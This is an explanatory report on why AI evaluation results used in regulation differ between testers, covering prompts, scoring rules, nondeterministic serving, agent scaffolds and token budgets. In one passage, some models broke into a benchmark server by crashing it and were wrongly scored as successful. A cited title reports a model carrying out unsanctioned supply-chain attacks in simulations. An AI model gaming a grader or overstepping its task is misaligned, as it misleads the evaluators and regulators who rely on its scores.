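# Standards and reproducibility for AI evaluations used in regulation

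## Evaluations, regulators and what reproducibility means

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks given to an AI model or system, with rules for scoring what it does. Developers use evaluations to judge whether a new model is safe to release, and governments increasingly rely on the results. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) write in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that a bad result could plausibly lead to a request from the EU's AI Office for safety measures, removal of the model from the market or, in extreme cases, a fine. A result with such consequences should not depend on who ran the test. Standards are agreed ways of running, scoring and reporting evaluations, intended to make results consistent across testers.

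Suppose a developer tests a new model on a set of hacking tasks and reports that it succeeds four times out of five on tasks that would take a skilled person about 40 minutes. The regulator requires extra safeguards only when that figure reaches two hours, so the developer releases the model without them. A government institute then runs the same tasks on the same model and gets a figure of about four hours.

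The developer and the two-hour line are invented, but the two scores are real. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, obtained both from the same recent model and published them in *More compute, more capability* (2026). The tests differed in how many tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes) the model could use on each task: 2.5 million for the lower score and 50 million for the higher. Developers do publish reassuring findings. For example, OpenAI reported that its o3 and o4-mini models did not reach the "High" threshold in any of the three risk categories it tracks.

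Before acting on such a gap, the regulator would have to find out whether both parties tested the same version of the model with the same safeguards switched on, and how much each allowed it to spend. It would also need to know how much each score varies when the same party reruns the test, because a gap means little if that variation is just as large. Then it would have to decide, using evidence other than the scores, which budget is closer to what a real attacker could afford.

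### How an evaluation works

A benchmark is a fixed, reusable evaluation with its own tasks and scoring method. One example is ARC, a collection of school science questions, nearly all of which have four possible answers. A program called a harness turns each question into a prompt, sends it to the model, collects the answer, scores it and keeps the logs. Scoring is mechanical, since each answer either matches the key or does not. The harness then averages the results.

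Even a test this simple can be run in different ways. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) compares two common ways of putting ARC questions to a model. In one, the model is given the lettered options and chooses a letter. In the other, it is given only the question, and the harness works out which option's text the model rates as the most likely continuation. Mixtral-8x7B, a model with downloadable weights, scored 81.3% with the letters and 56.7% without them. GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model, scored 26.6% with the letters, which is little better than guessing, and 38.0% without them. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, also shift by several percentage points depending on whether the average gives equal weight to each question or to each subject.

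The protocol is the full set of choices about how to run a benchmark, including prompts, settings, number of attempts and scoring. Two parties can therefore run the same benchmark under different protocols and publish results that only look comparable.

Free-text answers are harder to score because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Biderman and colleagues point out that the best automatic tools for recognising that two sentences mean the same thing are language models, the same kind of system being tested. Many evaluators still use a language model as a grader to score another model's answers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), a group of nine countries and the EU, advises evaluators in its *Best Practice* (2026) to check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. Rerunning the evaluation requires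 the same grader as well as the same tasks.

For tasks that take many steps, such as breaking into a server or repairing a program, the evaluator adds an agent scaffold, a program that lets the model use tools and act repeatedly until it finishes or runs out of budget. The scaffold affects the score. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tends to get lower scores than other evaluators on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) attributes this to likely differences in scaffolding, token budget and the standing instructions given to the model.

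Elicitation means bringing out what a model can do, for example with better prompts, tools or more computation. UK AISI's larger token budget was a form of elicitation. Results can also be affected by the serving configuration, which is how a provider runs the model for its users, including the numerical precision of its calculations and how much text it can take in at once. The Network warns that two providers may offer the same model with materially different capabilities.

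### Repeatability, reproducibility, comparability and validity

Repeatability is agreement between results when the same party runs the same evaluation again under the same conditions. If a model has an even chance of solving each task in a 200-task benchmark, its scores will average 50%, but single runs will vary around that figure with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 200). A model that always solves the same 100 tasks and always fails the rest will score exactly 50% on every run. An evaluator cannot tell from a single run which kind of model they have.

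Reproducibility means that a different party running the same evaluation on the same model gets matching results. When CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, it ran the model on cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings. It reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, to rule out mistakes in that set-up.

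DeepSeek and CAISI still disagreed about how good DeepSeek V4 Pro was. DeepSeek's figures put it roughly level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The difference came largely from the choice of benchmarks. In CAISI's runs, V4 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 were almost tied on GPQA-Diamond, at 90% and 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. So a second laboratory can confirm a developer's number and still reject the developer's conclusion.

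Two scores are comparable if the difference between them can be interpreted. In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each using its own cybersecurity tasks. According to NIST, the model solved 32.5% of the American tasks and 36% of the British tasks at "apprentice" level. The 3.5-point difference cannot be interpreted because the tasks were different. Comparisons between models on the same set of tasks are sounder. The upgraded model scored slightly below the best reference model on the American tasks (35%) and above the best one on the British apprentice tasks (29%).

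An evaluation is valid if it measures what it is said to measure and its results apply to behaviour outside the test. Paskov and colleagues give the example of Llama 3, which Meta tested to see whether it would comply with requests for harmful content. The test did not account for how cheaply anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. However carefully Meta ran it, the result was weak evidence about the risk from a model that anyone could download and alter.

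A reproducible result can still be wrong. In one benchmark that CAISI uses, a model must break into a server through a particular known flaw. Some models instead crashed the server by overloading it, and the scoring program counted that as a success. NIST puts the rate of such "grader gaming" at 4.8% on this benchmark. Two laboratories using the same tasks and scoring program would both count the crashes as successes, so their results would agree partly because they shared an error.

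Shared token limits have a similar effect. UK AISI has a simulated attack exercise, "The Last Ones", that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI found that no model could complete it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten laboratories using 2.5 million tokens each would all report failure, and a regulator would be wrong to take their agreement as proof of safety. Reproducibility is useful because it shows that a result does not depend on who produced it, but the regulator needs separate evidence that the result is valid.

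### Different uses of the same words

Researchers do not use "repeatability" and "reproducibility" consistently. The oldest relevant definitions come from measurement science. The JCGM, the committee behind the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), defines repeatability as how closely measurements agree when the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same over a short period. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ, and a specification should say what changed and what did not. Both are therefore quantities rather than yes-or-no properties. *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML* (2021) stresses that neither means much until the conditions are known.

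The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing, cited the VIM as the source of its terms but added a third, "replicability". *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (2018) notes that the VIM does not define this word. The ACM later swapped its definitions of reproducibility and replicability to match wider scientific usage, according to *Repeatability, Reproducibility, Replicability, Reusability (4R) in Journals' Policies and Software/Data Management* (2023).

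| | Same team, same set-up | Different team, original code and data | Different team, its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement science (VIM) | repeatability | reproducibility | reproducibility |
| ACM, before the swap | repeatability | replicability | reproducibility |
| ACM, after the swap | repeatability | reproducibility | replicability |

In machine learning, "reproducibility" has an even wider range of meanings. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 101 papers and found that the term covered eight different concerns. Only 16.8% of the papers dealt mainly with whether another team can get the same result from the original code and data, while 19.8% were about how to tell which of two models is better.

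Definitions of "reproducibility" still differ. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) uses the word for the consistency of a model's answers when a question is reworded. For GPT-5, reproducibility in this sense was higher than repeatability on 13 of 15 questions. In a measurement laboratory that would be unusual, because new operators and equipment normally add variation. Paskov and colleagues use the word for consistent results from the same data, code and conditions, without requiring a second party. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives its own definition.

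The ACM's terms fit commercial language models poorly. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) points out that the model may change between the original study and the rerun, and that the published materials are often incomplete, so that the rerun counts as neither reproduction nor replication.

From here on, reproducibility means that a different party gets the same result when it runs the same evaluation on the same model. This is closest to how measurement science uses the term. The second party may use its own harness or a different budget, but it has to say so. By this definition, the developer and the institute in the opening example failed to reproduce each other's result because their token budgets differed.

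### Who runs evaluations, and what they can see

Developers have the most access to a model. They hold its weights, can run versions without safeguards, and can test for as long as their release schedule allows. They publish results in model reports, also known as system cards. As Biderman and colleagues write, evaluations "are not just scorecards: they are advertisements", and developers have the strongest motive to look good.

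Third-party evaluators, organisations that test models they did not develop, usually see much less. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort model access into three levels in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, the evaluator can send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access covers everything, including further training of the model. Black-box access is the norm. An evaluator without pre-release access has to test the commercial product. Its safeguards can hide what the model can do, and its usage limits may prevent enough runs for a statistically meaningful result.

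These limits make results harder to reproduce. The version of ARC without lettered options needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not supply. Without them, an outsider cannot run the developer's test and must either use another scoring method or trust the developer's number. Evaluators also need to know which prompts and settings the developer used, or they cannot tell why the scores differ. With only a few days, they may not be able to rerun anything. Charnock and colleagues note that UK AISI and Apollo Research, a third-party evaluator, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

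As that case shows, a government institute does not always get more time than a private evaluator, but it may get a different version of the model. *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that UK AISI tested OpenAI's model before its public release with the filters against cyber misuse turned off. AISI describes such choices as common practice when measuring a model's maximum capability, and acknowledges that the public cannot buy the models in that form. A third party that tested the public product might well get a lower score, and both scores could be correct because they would describe different systems.

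Models with downloadable weights remove much of this difficulty. UK AISI and CAISI could both work on the Chinese model Kimi K3 for a joint assessment of its cyber capabilities in July 2026, and anyone with enough hardware can run such a model again. The institutes mainly inform governments, while the EU's AI Office can both evaluate a model and act against its developer. The AI Act also lets the Office appoint independent experts to do the testing.

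Several kinds of proposal aim to make evaluation results agree. Shared software such as UK AISI's Inspect gives different parties a common harness. NIST and the Network have written procedures for choosing and recording a protocol, while reporting templates list the details a developer should publish. Formal standards from the international bodies ISO and IEC, and from their European counterparts, could give some of these practices a recognised place in regulation. In joint tests, several laboratories evaluate the same model and measure how much their results differ. Where the tasks or the model must stay secret, some arrangements let an outsider check a result without seeing everything behind it.

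## Why the same test gives different scores

In 2023, users of a public ranking of language models noticed that Meta's LLaMA-65B scored far lower on the MMLU benchmark than Meta had reported. Hugging Face, the company that runs the ranking, reran the benchmark with three programs that used the same questions, and published the results in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* LLaMA-65B scored 63.7% with Stanford University's HELM and 63.6% with the code written by the benchmark's creators. It scored 48.8% with the program used for the ranking, which came from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The order of the models also changed, with Falcon-40B scoring four points higher than LLaMA-65B in EleutherAI's program and almost seven points lower in HELM.

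The programs put slightly different text around each question and used different rules to decide whether an answer was right. Contributors to EleutherAI's harness soon rewrote its MMLU test to match the original code, which closed this gap. Similar choices come up at every stage of a run, from picking the questions to averaging the results.

### Tasks and data versions

Two testers who name the same benchmark may still be using different questions. Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) describe such a case in *Every Eval Ever*. They tried to reproduce results that Stanford had published with HELM by rerunning fourteen benchmarks on three older open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B), and compared their score on each question with the official one. The questions matched in 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The three mismatches were all on Entity-Matching, in which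 the model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product.

Both sets of Entity-Matching records held 1,000 examples with the same numbering but had no examples in common. HELM builds a table of product pairs with pandas, a data-processing library, then draws 1,000 of them using a fixed random seed. A newer version of pandas put the rows in a different order, so the same seed picked different pairs. Anyone who matched the results by example number would have compared answers to unrelated questions.

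A model's scores on two sets of test questions will differ even if it is equally good at both. For a model that is right half the time, the gap between two independent draws of 1,000 examples has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points. The gap tends to be larger with smaller sets. The Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, that evaluators adjust their prompts on 70–80% of a benchmark's items and report the score on the rest. If two laboratories each set aside 50 tasks at random from the same 200 for reporting, the scores of a model that always solves the same half of the 200 would differ with a standard deviation of almost 9 points. The laboratories can avoid this difference by agreeing on the split.

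### Prompts and worked examples

In the LLaMA case, the original code opened each prompt with a line naming the subject. EleutherAI's harness left that line out and put the word "Choices" above the options. All three programs placed five worked examples before each question to show the model what kind of reply to give. Hugging Face notes that the order of these examples can vary between programs, which could also make scores differ.

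Prompt format can change a model's score a great deal. On the easier part of the ARC benchmark, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 72.4% without lettered options and 26.5% with them, a wider gap than on the harder part. After reading the model's outputs on similar tests, Biderman and colleagues concluded that it was failing to follow the lettered format. Current models are much better at following instructions, so they are less likely to fail in this way, and the 46-point gap is a poor guide to how much format affects their scores.

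Giving every model the same prompt makes scores easier to compare. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) describes an attempt to do this, using the same five worked examples per subject for every model and the same prompts for all but Anthropic's Claude. But a shared prompt may suit some models better than others, and developers can train for it. Biderman and colleagues report that people tuned models to the exact separator tokens used in Hugging Face's ranking. A regulator worried about dangerous capabilities would want each model tested with a prompt that works well for it, but two laboratories searching for such a prompt will probably choose different ones.

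### Sampling settings and reasoning effort

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When the temperature setting is zero, the software always picks the most probable token, and at higher settings it picks more randomly. Two runs at a temperature above zero can therefore differ even if nothing else has changed.

In the HELM rerun, random sampling explains most of the disagreement on WikiFact, a test of factual recall that uses a temperature of 1. The new and official scores agreed on about 92% of items for each of the three models. Batzner and colleagues show how chance can produce this level of agreement. If a model has probability *p* of getting an item right, two independent runs agree when both succeed or both fail, so the probability of agreement is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². That is 92% when *p* is 0.04 and 50% when *p* is 0.5. Two runs can disagree on 8% of items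 and still have almost the same average, because each run gets some items right that the other gets wrong.

The comparison also showed that published settings do not always match what was run. HELM's published settings specified five answers per WikiFact question, but its official files contained only one.

Reusing a random seed makes the software repeat the same sequence of random picks. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that this controls only sampling and does not remove numerical differences in the model's calculations.

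Many recent models also have a reasoning-effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. The Network advises evaluators to report it because higher effort generally raises scores, especially in fields such as advanced mathematics. Evaluators also set a token budget, and differences in that budget produced UK AISI's two very different results for one model.

### Why outputs vary at temperature zero

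The same prompt often produces different texts even at temperature zero, when it should always produce the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a September 2025 test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a Chinese open model, to write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

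The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its graphics processors (GPUs) split up long sums differently depending on the batch size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities depending on how busy the server is. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

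Thinking Machines Lab shows that results vary mainly because other users' traffic changes the batch a server processes. An outside evaluator cannot see or control that traffic. A common earlier explanation was that GPU cores finish their work in an unpredictable order, but this is not the main problem, since a server given exactly the same batch returns exactly the same results.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much scores vary with hardware and batch size. They ran four small open models at temperature zero in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the set-ups when the calculations used BF16, a common 16-bit number format. With FP32, a more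 precise 32-bit format, its accuracy did not vary.

AIME has 30 problems, so 9 points is fewer than three of them. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation for the same model was about 1 point. Models that reason at length varied more than models that answer directly, because small errors build up over a long text and the two most likely tokens often have nearly equal probabilities. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites earlier work in which accuracy on commercial services also moved by double-digit percentages between temperature-zero runs of the same evaluations. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that the shifts in token probabilities may also affect results at higher temperatures.

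Engineers can remove this variation, but doing so makes the model run more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the GPU code so that it adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 Feynman texts then came out identical. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new code. SGLang's developers reduced the average slowdown to 34% in their program for serving models, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

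The slowdown was greater on much larger models. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that code of this kind more than doubled response times and cut the amount of work a server could do by up to 74%. Their own method pads each batch to a fixed size while the model is writing, so it can still use most of the fast standard code. It handled 15–324% more work than the earlier approach. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that applies determinism only to the requests that need it. A provider could use a similar system to give evaluators exact repeats without slowing down its other customers much.

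Deterministic modes still do not always produce identical outputs. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested those of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program. Most set-ups passed every test with Llama3.1-8B, but with Gemma3-4B all four produced mismatches in every category. In one vLLM set-up, only 193 of 296 comparisons matched when the batch changed. The tests required the model's raw numerical outputs to match to the last bit, and many mismatches would not change the text. Vosti, the group's own serving program, has a machine-checked proof of determinism and matched in all 5,488 comparisons. It was faster than vLLM's deterministic modes but slower than ordinary serving.

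Deterministic serving mainly helps with repeatability. Zhao and colleagues state that their guarantee does not extend to different hardware, software versions or number formats, so two laboratories with different GPUs may still get different texts. Deterministic serving also does not make a score more accurate. If a model normally solves a task half the time, fixing every source of randomness makes it always succeed or always fail, and rerunning the test provides no new information. Exact repeats are more useful for auditing, where a second party wants to confirm that a set of logs came from the stated model and settings.

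### Providers and serving configurations

The HELM rerun shows how much a score can depend on who runs the model. SyntheticReasoning-Natural is a benchmark of logic problems written in ordinary English. In the official records, Pythia-6.9B gave an empty answer every time and scored zero. When Batzner and colleagues ran the model with the same prompts and a temperature of zero, it gave real answers and got some right.

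The researchers traced the difference to the provider. HELM appears to have sent the official requests to Together.ai, a company that hosts models, while the rerun used Hugging Face's software on local machines. The answers in the official run began with a line break, and HELM's settings cut each answer off at the first line break, so nothing was left to score and the model appeared to have failed every problem. The published settings did not name the provider, so the researchers had to work it out from HELM's log files and source code.

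Batzner and colleagues have collected more than 200,000 evaluation results in a shared format, and 98% of the entries do not record which inference platform ran the model. The platform can affect scores because the provider's software may contain bugs that change the model's answers, such as an error in the template that wraps each message.

The Network recommends a small trial run to check that results roughly match the developer's scores or other published ones, which catches broken set-ups. However, an evaluator who keeps adjusting the set-up until the results match the developer's can no longer present those results as independent confirmation. Evaluators can also compare outputs directly. *Beyond Reproducibility* cites a method that detects when a provider has switched to a cheaper or less precise version of a model, but the method relies on outputs that would otherwise be identical.

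### Scoring the answers

When a model replies in free text, the harness has to extract the answer, often by searching for a fixed pattern such as "The answer is B". A correct answer that doesn't match the pattern gets no credit. Biderman and colleagues point out that without the extraction code or the model's outputs, readers cannot tell formatting errors from wrong answers.

Harnesses score multiple-choice questions by different rules. In an invented example, the question is "What mainly causes the tides?" and the options are A, "The wind"; B, "The pull of the Moon's gravity on the oceans"; C, "Rain"; and D, "Earthquakes". Suppose the model is likely to begin with "The answer is B", so its most probable next token is "The", at 40%. The letter B has a probability of 25%, A 20%, C 5% and D 3%.

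The original MMLU code compares only the probabilities of the four letters, while HELM uses the token the model would actually write. EleutherAI's harness, in its early 2023 version, compared complete answers by multiplying the probability of the letter by the probability of each token after it. Suppose a model gives the letter A a probability of 20% and B 25%, then gives the rest of the answer a probability of 90% for A but only 50% for B, which is longer. The products are 18% for A and 12.5% for B, so A now scores higher. Because this method tends to lower the scores of long answers, some evaluators correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. If answer A has 4 tokens and answer B has 12, this correction puts B ahead again.

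| Rule | What it compares | Answer chosen | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | the four letters: B 25%, A 20% | B | right |
| HELM | all tokens: "The" 40%, B 25% | none | wrong |
| EleutherAI, early 2023 | complete answers: A 18%, B 12.5% | A | wrong |
| Complete answers, corrected for length | average per token: B 84%, A 65% | B | right |

The scoring rule can change a score by ten points. Biderman and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the same MMLU prompts and scored it at 58.6% when they compared letters and 48.3% when they compared the text of the options. This suggests that the scoring rule caused much of the LLaMA-65B gap.

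No scoring rule is neutral. Hugging Face observes that comparing only the probabilities of the four answer letters may help weaker models too much, because it hides replies that are not valid answers. HELM's rule is closer to ordinary use and works with any commercial service because it needs no token probabilities, but a model can lose points for a formatting mistake.

When evaluators use a language model as the grader, its mistakes also affect the score. Suppose the model being tested answers 60% of questions correctly. A strict grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones will produce a score of 56%. A lenient grader that rejects 2% of correct answers and accepts 15% of wrong ones will produce a score of about 65%. Two laboratories using these graders would differ by about nine points on identical answers. The Network suggests using several graders and measuring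 how often they agree, though the graders may make the same mistakes.

### Averaging the results

Evaluators who run each task several times must decide how to combine the attempts. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each benchmark task on every attempt. Its average score is 30%. If a task counts as solved when at least one of five attempts succeeds, the expected score rises to 83%. If most of the five must succeed, it falls to 16%. A regulator concerned about an attacker who can keep trying would want the 83% figure, while a hospital buying a diagnostic tool would care more about the other two.

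Even a standard formula can have more than one version. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text (lower is better), and engineers often use it to check whether compressing a model has damaged it. They calculate it by adding up the model's prediction error (its loss) over the text, dividing by the text's length and taking the exponential. Batzner and colleagues show that Llama-2-7B has a perplexity of 5.47 on the WikiText dataset if length is counted in tokens and 8.79 if it is counted in words, although the total loss is the same. Someone who compared a compressed model's 8.79 with the original's 5.47 would wrongly conclude that compression had made the model's predictions much worse.

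The choice between tokens and words also affects comparisons between models. OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, has a perplexity of 10.86 by tokens and 12.29 by words. Llama-2-7B's perplexity is half of OPT's by tokens but more than 70% of it by words. Models divide text into tokens differently, so Biderman and colleagues recommend comparing them with measures based on words or bytes.

### Which differences testers can remove

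| Cause | What helps | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions | publishing the exact items | tasks that testers must keep secret |
| Prompts, temperature, reasoning effort | recording and copying the settings | prompts chosen to suit each model |
| Random sampling | repeated runs | uncertainty from a small set of questions |
| Batching and rounding | repeated runs, or deterministic serving | differences in hardware and software |
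| Provider | naming it and its settings | changes the provider does not disclose |
| Answer extraction and scoring rule | publishing the code | commercial services that hide probabilities |
| Grader model | recording its version and instructions | errors that every run repeats |
| Averaging | stating the formula | none, if the individual scores are available |

Test records are most useful when they include the inputs and outputs as well as the instructions for producing them. The Entity-Matching testers had the same instructions and seed but got different questions. A published list of the questions would have exposed the problem immediately.

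Averaging repeated runs reduces the effect of chance, because the standard deviation of the average falls with the square root of the number of runs. In the earlier example of a 200-task benchmark, it is 3.5 points for one run and 1.1 for the average of ten. Biderman and colleagues reproduce a comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic models on the GPQA science benchmark in which one run and ten runs lead to very different conclusions about which models are better. Yuan and colleagues advise evaluators to sample at a temperature above zero, run the test several times and report the average with error bars. For evaluators who can do only one run at temperature zero, they recommend FP32.

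Repeating a test does not correct an error that occurs in every run. If Together.ai's answers always began with a line break, they would have come out empty in all of a hundred runs. Ten runs of AIME still cover only 30 problems, and a laboratory that always uses the same GPUs will not find out how much its results depend on them.

Some disagreements remain unexplained even when researchers have both sets of answers. After accounting for the mismatched examples, the empty answers and the random sampling, Batzner and colleagues still found differences in the HELM rerun, mostly in answers from Pythia-6.9B. They suspect the serving software but could not rule out differences in the copy of the model, the number format or the way text was divided into tokens.

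## Why tests of AI agents are harder to repeat

In a question-and-answer test, the harness marks the model's reply, whereas an agent test lets the model take actions. In a "capture the flag" exercise, for example, the evaluator hides a short string of characters (the flag) in a simulated computer system, and the agent has to find it by exploiting the system's weaknesses. The scaffold passes each of the agent's commands to the system and returns the output, until the agent finds the flag or reaches a limit on time, tokens or money.

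The results of agent tests, like those of other tests, depend on prompts, sampling, providers and scoring rules. They also depend on the tools, the state of the simulated system, the stopping rules and how the scaffold shortens a history too long for the model to read. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that an agent's instructions come partly from the benchmark, partly from the scaffold and partly from the model's provider, so it can be hard to reconstruct what the agent saw. The Network's written guidance does not cover agent tests, and few public results record these settings.

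### Small differences in a long run

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and the agent cannot recover from a mistake. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish 61% of its runs. At 98% per step, it will finish only 36%. Real agents often repair their mistakes, which narrows the gap, but repairs use time and tokens.

Repeated runs of the same agent also differ. A model can pick a different word even at temperature zero, and in an agent test that word may be part of a command. The system then returns a different output, which affects every later step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified with three models and two scaffolds. Scores based on one run per task differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was used, and the standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature zero. An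 improvement of two or three points may therefore be noise.

The computer that hosts the simulated system can also affect an agent's score. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six different allocations of computing resources. Scores with the largest and smallest allocations differed by six points. Up to about three times the specified resources, the extra capacity mostly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's ability. Beyond that, it helped agents solve tasks they had previously failed.

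*Terminal-Bench leaderboard rankings*, a forum analysis, found that less than six points separated fifth and thirteenth place on the benchmark's public ranking, and that 24 of the 25 pairs of neighbours were too close to tell apart statistically. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers reset each task's limits on time, processor and memory. They first ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits that left the scores unchanged.

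Scaffolds seem to affect token use more than success rates. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three openly available scaffolds on 50 tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most eight percentage points, or four tasks, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, this difference can also affect success rates, because a scaffold that uses more tokens reaches the limit sooner.

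### Computation budgets

UK AISI has measured the effect of such limits more thoroughly than anyone else. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests that AISI and the security company Irregular ran on their private hacking tasks with much larger token budgets than usual. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. To illustrate the danger, AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a risk threshold. That increase would average between five and six percentage points per doubling.

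Budgets also affect how fast AI appears to improve. AISI tracks progress by a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 80% of the time. (In other work it has used 50%, which gives a longer horizon for the same model.) The best models had a horizon of about two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. From tests at the lower budget, AISI had estimated that horizons on its hacking tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. An increase of that size would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about three months.

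The trend steepens because long tasks need more tokens and newer models make better use of them. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for work that takes a person one minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models have improved most on those tasks.

Larger budgets do not help everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, with five runs per task in each condition. They compared the score at the largest budget that testers typically use with the score at a higher one:

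| Benchmark | Content | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised to | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | software repairs | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

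The small gains on the two software benchmarks are partly due to their high starting budgets. When AISI measured from 1 million tokens instead, a tenfold increase in budget raised performance on them by about 25%. On HealthBench, every model had stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

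Two laboratories with the same token limit can still get different results if they use the tokens differently. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit as many answers as they liked. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised the score 25 points above that of the first submission when models were told whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they were not. In both conditions, a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, although a user without the answer key would not know which one to pick. Dividing a fixed number of tokens among ten separate attempts, and counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, raised the solve rate from 50% to 78% on HealthBench but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath.

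Scores cannot be compared unless their budgets are reported. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal budgets across a wide range, and reporting a curve of how the score changes with the budget. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* also calls for such curves. METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, considers a score alone sufficient if the budget was reasonable and extra spending barely changes the score. Regulators can use the same criterion. If the curve is still rising where the evaluation stops, the score is only a lower bound. A flat curve may not mean that the agent has reached its limit, because a poor scaffold or a time limit can also stop it from improving.

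The cost of measuring the curve grows with every model, scaffold and budget compared. AISI's runs at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 107 tasks, the size of the full evaluation described in *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, would cost roughly $5,000 per model, which an institute can afford. In the same work, 20 runs cut off at 1 million tokens were enough to tell successive generations of models apart, so shorter runs can save some of this money. However, they could not show which new tasks a new model would be able to solve, which is what a regulator watching for dangerous capabilities most needs to know.

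### Reliability across repeated runs

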